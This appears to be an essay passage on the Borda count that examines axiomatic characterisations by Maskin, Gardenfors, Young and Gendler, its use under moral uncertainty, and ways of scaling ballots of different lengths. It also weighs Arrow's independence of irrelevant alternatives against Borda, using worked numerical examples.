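The central step of the proof needs only three rankings. Suppose a third of the people rank X, Y, Z, a third rank Y, Z, X and a third rank Z, X, Y, and suppose the method puts X above Y. If we rename X as Y, Y as Z and Z as X, neutrality requires the method to put Y above Z. But the renaming only changes which people hold which ranking, so by anonymity the method must also put Y above Z in the original case. Renaming once more puts Z above X. The method would then rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is impossible. The same argument rules out putting Y above X, so the two must tie.

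X is directly above Y in two of the three rankings (X, Y, Z and Z, X, Y) and two places below Y in the other (Y, Z, X). Modified independence makes the first two interchangeable, so X and Y tie whenever a third of the people rank Y, Z, X, however the rest divide between the first two. Positive responsiveness then implies that X wins if fewer than a third rank Y, Z, X, and that Y wins if more do. One person who ranks Y two places above X therefore balances two people who rank X one place above Y, as under Borda's equally spaced scores.

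To cover all six rankings of three options, Maskin starts from four kinds of tied profile. In the first, half the people rank X one place above Y and half rank Y one place above X. The second is the same but with gaps of two places. In the other two, a third of the people rank one option two places above the other, and two thirds rank it one place below. Every profile in which X and Y have equal Borda totals has the same mix of gaps as some combination of these four. Ranking consistency and continuity extend the ties to the combinations, and positive responsiveness again settles the remaining cases.

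The proof also fixes how one person's gaps compare with another's. Maskin calls this an "emergent property" of the axioms, since none of them refers to comparisons between people. Yet anonymity is a requirement about how to treat ballots. It treats two people with the same ballot alike even if one has a hundred times as much at stake, so it gives no evidence that people's utilities are on the same scale.

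Gardenfors (1973), in *Positionalist Voting Functions*, had already given a shorter argument for equal steps. He assumed a method that adds up scores and treats all voters alike and all options alike. He also assumed a forerunner of modified independence, under which other options can move from above both X and Y to below both without affecting the collective order of X and Y. If one person ranks X, Y and then the rest, another ranks Y, X and then the rest, and everyone else is indifferent between all the options, then X and Y tie by symmetry. The condition keeps them tied if X and Y move down the first person's ranking while staying next to each other, so a step lower down must be worth as much as a step at the top. If the method also respects unanimous preferences, the steps are positive and the result is Borda.

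Here the equal steps come directly from the independence condition. A weaker condition, which only requires options above both X and Y to stay above them and options below both to stay below, allows other scores. Gardenfors's example subtracts the number of options above an option from the number below it, then squares the difference and keeps its sign. Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, the scores for five options are 1, 0.625, 0.5, 0.375 and 0. The steps are larger at the ends, as they are for normally distributed utilities. An observer who believes utilities are roughly normal has no reason to accept the stronger condition.

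Unlike Maskin, Gardenfors did not take his own theorem as evidence that Borda scores measure intensity. A positional rule assigns the same numbers to everyone with a given ranking, whereas a method based on intensity would let voters choose their own. He thought critics had unjustly treated Borda as a "(stupid) preference intensity amalgamating method". He and Maskin defend the rule with closely related conditions, so accepting those conditions doesn't settle whether the scores measure intensity.

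In 1974, H. Peyton Young derived equal steps in another way, from four conditions. Two of them, neutrality and consistency when groups combine, also appear in his theorem on positional scoring rules. The third is that a single voter's favourite wins if nobody else votes, and the fourth, cancellation, is that all options tie if every pair of options splits the voters evenly. Suppose one person ranks X, Y, Z and another ranks Z, Y, X. Each pair splits one to one, so Y has to tie with the others, and the score for the middle place must be exactly halfway between those for first and last. Cancellation is a rule about how to treat opposing votes and doesn't need a claim about utilities, so it requires this tie whether Y is worth 0.9 or 0.1 to both people.

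Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz came closer to measuring intensity in 1952. They assumed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of preference levels, and that moving up one level matters equally for every person and at every point on the scale. Adding up each option's levels across people then gives the collective ranking. A Borda score is similar, but it counts options on the ballot instead of levels, so two options can be many levels apart and still be adjacent in the ranking if no listed option falls between them. Even a complete count of levels would give more influence to people who notice finer differences, because they would have more levels, whether or not they had more at stake.

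### Rules that survive without some of the axioms

Ranking consistency is necessary when there are three options, though it seems a minor technical condition. Gendler's counterexample splits voters into two groups: those who rank X, Y, Z or Y, Z, X or Z, X, Y, and those with the three remaining rankings. For each group, the rule takes the difference between the Borda totals of X and Y and multiplies it by 2 plus the group's share of all voters, so voters in the larger group count for slightly more.

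With 31 voters, this can overturn a narrow Borda result. Suppose 19 rank X one place above Y, 8 rank Y two places above X and 4 rank Y one place above X. Y is ahead on Borda points by 16 + 4 − 19 = 1. The first 27 voters belong to one group and together put X ahead by 3, while the other 4 put Y ahead by 4. After weighting, X's lead is 3 × 2.87 = 8.61 and Y's is 4 × 2.13 = 8.52, so X ranks higher. The rule satisfies modified independence because, with three options, the gap between X and Y on a ballot shows which group the voter is in. There is no obvious reason to use such a rule, but it shows that accepting the other conditions doesn't logically commit someone to Borda.

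*Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler 2024) proves that, with four or more options, Borda is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition. The Pareto condition is that if everyone prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y. Ranking consistency and continuity are no longer needed. If the number of voters is finite, dropping the Pareto condition allows only two other rules, which are reversed Borda and a permanent tie between all options. If it is infinite, dropping the condition also allows some exotic rules, which Gendler constructs with the axiom of choice. Anyone who rejects Borda for four or more options must therefore reject at least one of the five conditions, and modified independence is the most natural one to reject.

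Giving all voters equal roles is not enough to force equal steps. *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (2024) replaces anonymity with a weaker condition called transitive anonymity. Any voter can take any other voter's place through some reshuffling of the electorate that leaves the result unchanged, but other reshufflings may change it. For example, dividing voters into equal districts can give everyone the same role while making the result depend on who is grouped with whom. With three options and a number of voters that is at least 11 and not divisible by 3, this condition allows rules that differ sharply from Borda. Such rules exist even if voters can only submit the three rankings in the central step of Maskin's proof.

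### Whether differences between totals mean anything

These theorems are about which option ranks higher. To use Borda totals as cardinal utilities, we would also need to know what the differences between them mean. Marchant (1998) observed that most theoretical papers use the score only to derive a ranking, while some practical ones implicitly give it cardinal properties. He therefore characterised the rule in a way that gives score differences an important role. Marchant (2000), in *Does the Borda rule provide more than a ranking?*, asked whether these differences are meaningful and found conditions very close to those for the classical rule. The axioms thus seem to need little change to cover differences as well as rankings.

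A meaningful difference in scores is not necessarily a difference in utility, though. In the 21-voter example with four options, B has 44 Borda points, C has 38 and D has 20, so C's lead over D is three times B's lead over C. Under plurality, B, C and D have 7, 6 and 0 first places, which keeps the same order but makes C's lead over D six times B's lead over C. Axioms can give us a reason to prefer the Borda ratio to the plurality ratio as a summary of the ballots, but they can't show that the voters gain three times as much welfare from having C instead of D as from having B instead of C.

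The same caution applies to a single person. In *Old rockers*, Villar interprets the number of options a person ranks below an option as that person's utility for it. But the conditions behind this interpretation determine only which of two options has the higher value. Squaring the numbers would preserve that order but make the steps larger at the top than at the bottom.

### When the option in between is a near copy

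Maskin's inequality fails if we know that some options resemble each other. Suppose X and Z are nearly identical bus routes, and Y is quite different. Each person's utilities for X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and their utility for Z is almost the same as for X. The expected gap between X and Y is 1/3, whether Z ranks just above or just below X. If someone ranks X first, Z second and Y third, we learn from Z's position only that they slightly prefer X to Z.

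Maskin's first election can arise in this way, with 45% ranking X, Z, Y and 55% ranking Y, X, Z. The expected gap between X and Y is the same for everyone, so Y, which the majority prefers, has the higher expected welfare. Borda nevertheless puts X first, by 245 points to 210. If the 45% slightly preferred Z to X instead, X would have 200 points and Y would win. Borda's choice between X and Y, which are quite different routes, therefore depends on how the 45% rank X against Z, which is almost the same route as X.

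Maskin replies to cases like this that a society usually chooses its voting method long before it knows what the options will be. At that point any option could turn out to be the copy, so utilities are exchangeable. In the bus example, if we don't yet know which two of the three routes are copies, the expected gap between neighbours in a ranking is 1/6, because half the time the neighbours are the copies. The expected gap between the top and bottom routes is 1/3. The two-to-one ratio is therefore correct on average across the possible pairs of copies.

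Once we know that X and Z are the copies, however, the expected gap between X and Y is 1/3 in either position, so the earlier average is no longer the best estimate. A neutral rule cannot use this information. A society may accept this to have a fixed rule that favours no option. But its reason for counting Z's position would then be the value of having such a rule, because we know that in this election Z's position is almost no evidence of how strongly anyone prefers X to Y.

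## The view that rank scores give each ranking an equal say

Someone who wants a fixed, even-handed rule may not care whether ranks reveal how strongly people feel. On this view a rank score is a share of influence, like a vote, and does not measure anything. Equal steps between ranks are meant to divide that influence fairly. The fullest statement of the view comes from moral philosophy, where the rankings belong to moral theories instead of people. William MacAskill set it out in a 2016 article, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord developed it further in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

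They ask what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. If every theory measured how much better one option is than another, in a common unit, we could weight each theory's verdict by how probable the theory seems and choose the option with the highest average. But some theories seem only to rank options. On Kant's view, as they read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Unlike Carla and Dev, who had utilities that their ballots left out, a purely ordinal theory has no hidden utilities to estimate.

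### The credence-weighted Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues treat each theory as a voter and weight its vote by the person's credence in the theory, meaning how probable the person thinks it is. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below that option minus the number it ranks above. This is twice the usual score minus a constant, so it selects the same winner. The option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the credence in the corresponding theory.

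In the main example, Julia is a judge who is almost certain that a defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him, but is much less likely to riot if she orders a retrial.

| Credence | Theory | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | A form of utilitarianism | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| 34% | Common-sense morality | Retrial, acquit, convict |
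| 31% | A theory based on duties | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Julia could follow the theory she finds most probable, or choose the option most likely to be best. Under either policy she would convict, although she thinks it 65% likely that convicting is the worst option. Both policies ignore everything below first place. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the retrial gets 134, acquittal 96 and conviction 70. MacAskill and colleagues consider the retrial clearly right because Julia is certain that it is at least second best.

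The retrial also wins both of its two-way contests, by 65 to 35 and 69 to 31, so this case gives no reason to prefer Borda to a rule that always elects such a winner. Their reason is Updating Consistency, the condition that becoming more confident in a theory should not make the result worse by that theory's own standard. They test it on the case of a military commander with four options and five theories.

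| Ranking | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst two-way defeat is smallest. At first this is D, which loses to C by 10 to 6. Then the commander hears a good argument for the last theory. D's defeat by C grows to 14 to 6, while B's worst defeats are only 11 to 9, so B wins, even though the last theory ranks D above B. In an election, the same flaw would mean that a group of voters got a worse result by turning up. Hervé Moulin proved that every method that elects an option that wins all its two-way contests, whenever there is one, has this flaw in some cases. Positional scoring rules don't have it. Under Borda, the same argument moves the commander from A to D, which the last theory ranks higher.

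Choosing the option most likely to be best also passes this test, because it is plurality voting with weighted votes. MacAskill and colleagues exclude it by requiring each place in a ranking to score more than the place below it. To make the steps between scores equal, they add Young's cancellation condition, which says that all options tie if, for every pair, credence is split evenly over which option is better.

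They consider an objection to cancellation. If someone is evenly split between a theory that ranks A, B, C and one that ranks C, B, A, then B may look like the safe choice. They reply that this is risk aversion, and that people who are risk-neutral when theories do measure value should be risk-neutral here too. But risk neutrality implies a tie only if B lies exactly halfway between A and C, and a theory that only ranks the options doesn't specify how far B is from either.

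### The charge that the rule invents gaps

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, objects that Borda scoring is arbitrary unless the rankings reflect hidden cardinal values, in which case the rule tacitly turns ordinal theories into cardinal ones. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, makes a similar point about any assignment of numbers. Giving the best of n options n points, the next n − 1, and so on commits a theory to gaps between options that the theory does not specify.

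MacAskill and colleagues deny that the scores represent how good the options are on an ordinal theory. This answers the charge of misrepresentation, since the scores are used only to count votes. But it doesn't explain why the steps between ranks should be equal. Treating ballots equally doesn't require equal steps, because any fixed score vector treats ballots equally. Plurality, for example, gives every ballot one point, which goes to its top-ranked option.

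A better answer uses the other description of the Borda score, as a total of votes in two-way contests. Julia's retrial has 134 points because it gets 65 votes in its contest with conviction and 69 in its contest with acquittal. Each theory gets one vote on each pair of options, wherever it ranks them, so the equal steps come from counting votes and require no hidden value. This defence still involves a choice of procedure, since one could count contests won instead of votes. The appeal to risk neutrality, by contrast, depends on treating the ranks as amounts, so Tarsney's charge applies to it.

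Tarsney returned to the objection in 2019 and proposed another rule, the McKelvey uncovered set. It discards an option if some rival beats it and everything that beats the rival also beats it. For Julia, only the retrial remains. But suppose a manager has to hire one of three people and has 30% credence in the ranking A, B, C, 30% in B, C, A and 40% in C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three remain. Under Borda, C wins with 110 points to A's 100 and B's 90. MacAskill and colleagues think this is obviously correct, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the most probable one should prevail.

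Carr proposes to represent a theory by all the sets of numbers consistent with it. For a purely ordinal theory, these are all the sets that preserve its ranking, and the resulting decision rules would generally forbid an option only if some other option matches or beats it on every theory. Julia would then be free to convict. Carr takes such permissive results as a sign that the theories in question may not really be ordinal. A purely ordinal theory can rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it can't make the second gap larger than the first, which Carr calls absurd.

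People who rank a set of options usually also have views about the size of the gaps between the options, which the ballot doesn't record. Giving each ranking an equal say then has a drawback that it doesn't have for purely ordinal theories, because the rule ignores real differences in those gaps.

### Losing by everyone's standard

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows how large this loss can be. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and are about to read an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but you don't know which. Afterwards you can act or decline. Declining is worth 4 on both theories. Acting is worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

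With only two options, Borda follows the more probable theory, so you will act whatever the argument turns out to be. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument supports it, so the expected value of your plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always declining is worth 4. The same holds if the second theory is true. You therefore know in advance that your plan is worse than always declining according to both theories. Scaling each theory's values to the same range or the same variance doesn't help, because with two options these methods also follow the more probable theory. The stakes in this example depend, perhaps oddly, on which argument you read, but Gustafsson gives a longer example in which they don't.

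The argument assumes that both theories measure value, since otherwise the 3.4 and the 4 would mean nothing, so it doesn't apply when every theory only ranks options, the case for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend Borda. It does apply to most elections. Suppose a committee of three votes on three proposals, each of which benefits two members by 1 and harms the third by 3, with a different loser each time. Majority vote, which is Borda with two options, passes all three. Every member ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and would have been better off if all three had failed. This follows from adding up each member's own gains and losses, without comparing them between members.

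Voting once on whole packages solves the problem. Each member ranks the eight packages by total benefit. With half points for ties, rejecting everything gets 12 points, passing any one proposal 11, any two 10, and all three 9. Gustafsson considers the corresponding remedy for moral theories, scoring whole plans instead of single choices. He objects that what you ought to do now would then depend on options no longer open to you. A committee can accept this more easily, because members often bind themselves to a package, but it has to know all the proposals in advance.

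Even arbitrary fixed exchange rates between the theories' units would also avoid the problem, which makes such rates less objectionable than they first appear. It also shows that the difficulty isn't limited to equal steps, because any rule that doesn't compare stakes will choose the more probable theory in Gustafsson's example.

### What to equalise

When everyone ranks the same options without ties, every ballot contains the same list of scores, so nobody has to define an equal say. The definition becomes important when rankings differ in length or contain ties, or when some people give ratings.

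One way to give each ranking an equal say is to give every ballot the same range, from 1 for its best option to 0 for its worst. Another is to give every ballot the same variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equal variance, partly because equal ranges favor anyone who divides the options into two groups.

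Suppose one voter rates five of ten options 1 and the other five 0. Another rates one option 1, one 0 and the remaining eight 0.5. Both ballots have a range of 1, but their variances are 0.25 and 0.05. The first voter's ratings differ by a full point in 25 of the 45 pairs, and the second voter's in only one. The first voter therefore has much more influence on most choices between two of these options.

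They also give two formal arguments for equal variance. In the first, we measure a ballot's say by its distance from the nearest ballot that scores all options the same, since such a ballot has no influence. If we treat the scores as coordinates and use straight-line distance, equal distance means equal variance. In the second, we measure how much the expected result improves, by a voter's own standard, if that voter's ballot gets slightly more weight and we know nothing about the other ballots. Equalising this gain also leads to equal variance under the assumptions they consider most natural. Other assumptions lead to other scalings, including equal ranges in the first argument, so their conclusion is tentative.

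Giving every ballot the same variance changes how ties are scored. Suppose one person ranks A and B equal, above C and D, which are also equal, and another ranks D, C, B, A. If each tie earns half a point, the first ballot's scores are 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and B and D tie overall at 3.5. The first ballot's variance is 1, compared with 1.25 for a ballot without ties. Rescaling the first ballot's scores to a variance of 1.25 makes B the winner.

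Critics of equal say for moral theories point out that one can't be unfair to a theory. One can be unfair to a person, so the view is easier to defend for elections than for moral theories, the case it was developed for. But people may well differ in how much they have at stake, whereas there is no fact about which of two incomparable theories has more at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a common scale might serve: describing how people's utilities really compare, deliberately limiting the influence of people with extreme preferences, or giving people a fair way to agree when no comparison exists. Equal variance is a factual claim only when the scale serves the first purpose.

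### Lists of different length

A ranking of m options with scores from 0 to m − 1 has variance (m² − 1)/12. This is 0.667 for three options and 8.25 for ten. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 divides the variance by (m − 1)², which gives

(m + 1) / (12(m − 1)).

When scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their variance is 0.167 for three options and 0.102 for ten, because the scores on a short list lie mostly at the ends of the range, while a long list has many in the middle. By the variance standard, equal ranges therefore give the longer list less say, whereas raw points give it more.

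Suppose Ann ranks only X, Y and Z, in that order. Ben ranks ten options, with Z first, Y fourth and X eighth. They have to choose one of the three options they both ranked.

| Scaling | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Z |
| Equal range | 1 + 0.22 = 1.22 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0 + 1 = 1 | X |
| Equal variance | 2.45 + 0.70 = 3.15 | 1.22 + 2.09 = 3.31 | 0 + 3.13 = 3.13 | Y |

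The scaling alone decides the winner. One step in Ann's ranking is worth one step in Ben's under raw points, 4.5 under equal range and about 3.5 under equal variance. If we ignored the seven options that only Ben ranked, the other three would tie.

The view that scores estimate hidden utilities gives another exchange rate. If all utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, neighbouring options are on average a quarter apart on Ann's list and an eleventh apart on Ben's, so one of her steps is worth 2.75 of his. Z then narrowly beats Y, by 1.16 to 1.14. Ben's longer ranking is better evidence about his utilities, so his estimated utilities are more spread out than Ann's. Giving both rankings equal variance removes this difference. Someone trying to maximise welfare would want to keep it, but someone who thinks Ann shouldn't lose influence for ranking fewer options would want it removed.

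### Rankings that stop early

Many people rank their first few choices and stop. *The Borda Class*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, compares three ways to score the options they leave off. All three assume that the voter likes the unlisted options less than the listed ones. If a voter lists k of m options, the listed ones get the usual scores of m − 1, m − 2, and so on. Pessimistic Borda gives each unlisted option 0. Optimistic Borda gives each one m − k − 1, as if it were next on the list. Averaged Borda gives each one half of that, which is the average score for the remaining places.

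Their example has four options and three voters. The first voter lists only A and then B, the second lists only B, and the third ranks all four in the order C, D, A, B.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B wins |
| Averaged | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | A and B tie |
| Optimistic | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | A and C tie |

The disagreement is partly about how much say a short ballot should have. The second voter's ballot has a variance of 1.69 under pessimistic scoring, 0.75 under averaged scoring and 0.19 under optimistic scoring, compared with 1.25 for a full ranking. Pessimistic scoring rewards voters who name only one favourite. In another of the paper's examples, four voters name only A, and five rank everything and put A last. Under pessimistic scoring, A wins with 12 points, against 10 for each of the others, although a majority prefers every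 other option to A. Averaged scoring would give the others 14 each.

Terzopoulou and Endriss also show that, among rules that keep Borda's equal steps for the listed options, each of the three is the only one to satisfy a particular condition. Under pessimistic scoring, an unlisted option's score doesn't depend on how many others the voter left off. Under optimistic scoring, moving an option between the last listed place and the unlisted group doesn't change its score. Averaged scoring is the only one of the three to satisfy cancellation on short ballots, so it suits anyone whose reason for accepting equal steps is that opposing comparisons should cancel out. It still gives short ballots less than an equal say by the variance standard. Rescaling all three ballots in the example to the same variance breaks the tie between A and B in B's favour.

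### Mixing rankings with ratings

When some people rank the options and others rate them, turning the ratings into rankings would treat everyone alike but lose the raters' information about the relative gaps between options. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the ratings and scaling them to the same variance as the Borda scores. If Ann ranks X, Y, Z, her scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If Ben rates X at 0, Y at 90 and Z at 100, his become −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. Y wins because it is in the middle for Ann and nearly the best for Ben. If Ben had only ranked the options, all three would have tied.

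Ben would have got the same scores with ratings of 50, 59 and 60, because scaling to equal variance preserves the ratios between a rater's gaps but not their overall size. To treat the scores as welfare, we would have to assume that all raters and rankers have equally much at stake, as measured by variance, and that the gaps between each ranker's successive options are equal. If the raters' scales are comparable with one another, MacAskill and colleagues scale them as a group, so someone whose ratings run from 0 to 100 keeps a range ten times as large as someone whose ratings run from 50 to 60.

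Combining the raters' scores first, then counting the resulting ranking once per rater alongside the other rankings, can give people a worse result than if they had stayed at home. Suppose four people rank A, B, C, two rate the options 20, 10 and 0, and three rate them 0, 10 and 20, all on a comparable scale. The raters' totals are 40, 50 and 60, so the ranking C, B, A counts five times and C wins. If the two raters who like A best stay at home, that ranking counts only three times and A wins. Scaling the individual ballots and adding them in one step elects A in both cases. Tarsney (2020), in *Vive la différence?*, argues that moral theories vary in structure in many ways beyond ordinal versus cardinal, and a pool of such theories may need more than these two kinds of input.

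In a mixed pool, the raters' scores also provide evidence about the rankers' utilities that rankings alone can't. If half the raters have Carla's utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, half have Dev's of 1, 0.1 and 0, and the rankers come from the same population, the best estimate for a ranker is 1, 0.5 and 0. These estimated utilities have a variance of 0.167, compared with 0.202 for each rater. Giving rankers the same variance as raters would therefore stretch their scores by about 10% beyond the best estimate. Someone who wants to maximise welfare should leave the scores unstretched, because the lower variance comes from averaging over Carla's and Dev's utilities, but a commitment to an equal say is a reason to stretch them, since rankers would otherwise lose influence because their ballots were less detailed.

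## The objection that the score depends on which options are listed

Suppose Ann prefers X to Y and there are no other options. On the 0-to-1 scale, Y has a Borda score of 0. If someone adds ten options that Ann likes less than Y, Y comes second out of twelve and its score rises to 0.91. Ann feels the same about Y as before, and perhaps nobody would ever choose any of the ten. Critics conclude that the score can't be a utility, because a utility is supposed to describe one person's attitude to one option and shouldn't change when the person and the option stay the same.

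Adding options would do little harm if the collective order of X and Y stayed the same. But different ballots can rank the new options in different places, which may reverse the group's order of X and Y. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) condition rules out such reversals.

### Arrow's condition and his reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives IIA in its modern form. Let R and R* be two profiles over the same list of options, and let f be a method that turns a profile into a collective ranking. Then, for any two options x and y:

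If every person orders x and y in R* as they do in R, then f(R*) orders x and y as f(R) does.

Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives even when the list of options stays the same. In Maskin's two elections, Y overtook X only because some voters moved Z from between X and Y to the bottom of their rankings.

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow defended the condition with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings. He thought it obvious that we should delete the dead candidate's name from the rankings and apply the procedure to what is left. Otherwise the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He gave Borda's method as an example of one that violates the condition, using two voters who rank x, y, z, w and a third who ranks z, w, x, y.

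| Candidates counted | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four (4, 3, 2, 1 points) | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Without y (3, 2, 1 points) | 7 | – | 7 | 4 |

With all four candidates, x wins. Without y, x and z tie, even though all three voters prefer x to y.

Several writers have objected that this story doesn't fit the condition, because IIA compares two profiles in which preferences differ, and nobody's preferences change when a candidate dies. For Borda, at least, whenever a deletion changes the order of the remaining options, there is also a violation of IIA on the full list. This is because deleting y has the same effect on the other candidates' leads over one another as moving y to the bottom of every ballot, where each of the others gets exactly one point per ballot for being above y. With y at the bottom of all three ballots, x and z tie at 10.

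Arrow added another reason for IIA in 1963. We can hope to observe people's preferences among the options society can choose, but not among those it can't. This is a reason to ignore people's views on unavailable options, but not their views on a third option that is on the ballot. Gerry Mackie makes a similar point about the American presidential election of 2000. Whether voters preferred Gore to Lincoln was irrelevant in the ordinary sense, but Nader was running, and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of Gore and Bush. IIA excludes both kinds of information when we compare Gore with Bush. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little has been said to justify the condition.

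Some reasons to reject IIA also have nothing to do with intensity. Fleurbaey's example is a division of fruit between two people. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask how they would feel about swapping baskets, and the swapped division is a third option. Under IIA, a comparison between two divisions can't use their preferences about a third. This makes IIA less plausible as a general requirement, but it doesn't show that Borda uses the extra information well.

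### A reversal among nine people

Five of nine people prefer A to B, so A wins 5 to 4 when these are the only two options. Then a third option, C, is added to the list.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C |
| 1 | B, A, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |

With 2, 1 and 0 points, B now has 13, A has 11 and C has 3. No voter has changed how they rank A against B. Everyone prefers B to C, so C was never a serious contender. A is still the first choice of a majority, so it would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. The example doesn't depend on clones, since no two of the options are next to each other on all nine ballots.

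Adding an option changes the difference in score between two others only on ballots that rank it between them, where the higher of the two gains one point over the other. Three people ranked B above C and C above A, and nobody ranked A above C and C above B, so adding C changed B's lead over A from −1 to 2.

Only B's supporters can help B in this way, so one new option can overturn a two-option vote only if the losing side has more than a third of the votes. With k new options, the losing side needs more than 1/(k + 2) of the votes. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) concludes that a majority of any size can be overturned this way. If 10% of people prefer one project and 90% another, adding nine slightly inferior versions of the first project is enough to make it win.

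Unequal steps between ranks don't necessarily prevent the reversal. If first place is worth 1, the middle place t and last place 0, A has 5 + t points and B has 4 + 5t, so B wins whenever t is above 0.25. The exponential distribution (t = 0.33) therefore gives the same reversal as Borda, and the Pareto distribution (t = 0.25) gives a tie.

### What the position of C can reveal

Defenders of Borda reply that three people rank C between B and A, which may show they prefer B to A by a wide margin. Maskin would therefore replace IIA with modified independence, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* recommends a similar condition. Both conditions take into account how many options a person ranks between two candidates.

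If all utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gap between neighbouring options is 1/3 with two options and 1/4 with three.

| Ranking | People | Expected gap before C is listed | Expected gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 1/3 in favour of A | 1/4 in favour of A |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1/3 in favour of B | 1/4 in favour of B |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1/3 in favour of B | 1/2 in favour of B |
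| Total | 9 | A ahead by 1/3 | B ahead by 1/2 |

Everyone's utilities for A and B stay fixed, but our estimate of them changes, as it should when we get new evidence. This answers the critics' opening argument only for someone who regards the score as an estimate. Someone who defends Borda as an equal say for each ranking needs a different argument. B's 13 points come from 4 votes over A and 9 over C, while A's 11 come from 5 over B and 6 over C. B is ahead only because it beats C by more, and it isn't obvious why that should matter to people who are choosing between A and B.

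The group picks A from two options but B from three, which can look inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. For example, a polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take that same apple if there is another one. Whether the nine people's reversal is a mistake therefore depends on what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to estimate welfare, it depends on whether C's position is good evidence about welfare.

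The comparisons with C are poor evidence about A and B if we already know that C is a near copy of another option, as with the two bus routes. If we know the options only by their labels, Nehring allows that these comparisons may be some reason, though perhaps only a slight one, to think better of whichever of A and B does better in them. Borda gives the comparison with C as much weight as the direct comparison between A and B.

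It also matters how C got onto the list. Suppose all nine people have the same gap of 0.25 between A and B, so A really is better, and B's backers look for an option to nominate. If people's utilities for other options are independent and uniform, the probability that an option falls between B and A for three particular supporters of B, and for none of the other six people, is 0.25³ × 0.75⁶, or about 1 in 360. Someone who can search through a thousand options and knows how people would rank them has a 94% chance of finding such an option. C's position would then be evidence of a thorough search, and anyone who took it as evidence of a large gap would be misled. Inferring a large gap is much safer if C was nominated without regard to where people would rank it.

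Finally, the rankings have to be sincere. Laplace expected voters to rank their favourite's main rival dishonestly low, and Borda is supposed to have answered this kind of objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people. Iain McLean thinks voting methods should satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because without it they are grossly open to manipulation.

### Scoring over a fixed list

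One remedy is to stop recounting positions whenever an option becomes unavailable. Under the narrow Borda rule, we count positions only among the options that people can choose. Under the broad Borda rule, we count them over a fixed reference set and then choose the available option with the highest score. With A, B and C as the reference set, the nine people's rankings give these results:

| Available options | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
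|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B wins (A 11, B 13, C 3) | B wins (A 11, B 13, C 3) |
| A, B | A wins, 5 to 4 | B wins, 13 to 11 |
| A, C | A wins, 6 to 3 | A wins, 11 to 3 |
| B, C | B wins, 9 to 0 | B wins, 13 to 3 |

Under the broad rule, C can drop out without affecting the order of A and B. The order in which a committee considers its options doesn't matter either, a property the economist Charles Plott called path independence. Under the narrow rule, a committee that first votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C ends up with A, while a committee that ranks all three at once ends up with B.

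The broad rule still violates IIA, because its choice between A and B depends on where people rank C. Arrow wanted a single collective ranking to settle the choice from every set of available options, and he wanted each choice to depend only on how people rank the options in that set. The broad rule meets only the first demand, and the narrow rule meets only the second. By Arrow's theorem, when there are at least three options, any method that meets both has a dictator, can't handle some combinations of individual rankings, or sometimes overrules a unanimous preference.

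Someone who treats ranks as evidence of utility should prefer the broad rule, even in the case of Arrow's dead candidate. Two of the three voters ranked y between x and z. If that was evidence of a large gap between x and z, it is still evidence after y has died, and removing y from the ballots discards it. With uniform utilities, the estimated totals are 2.0 for x and 1.6 for z if we keep y on the ballots, and 1.75 for each if we remove y.

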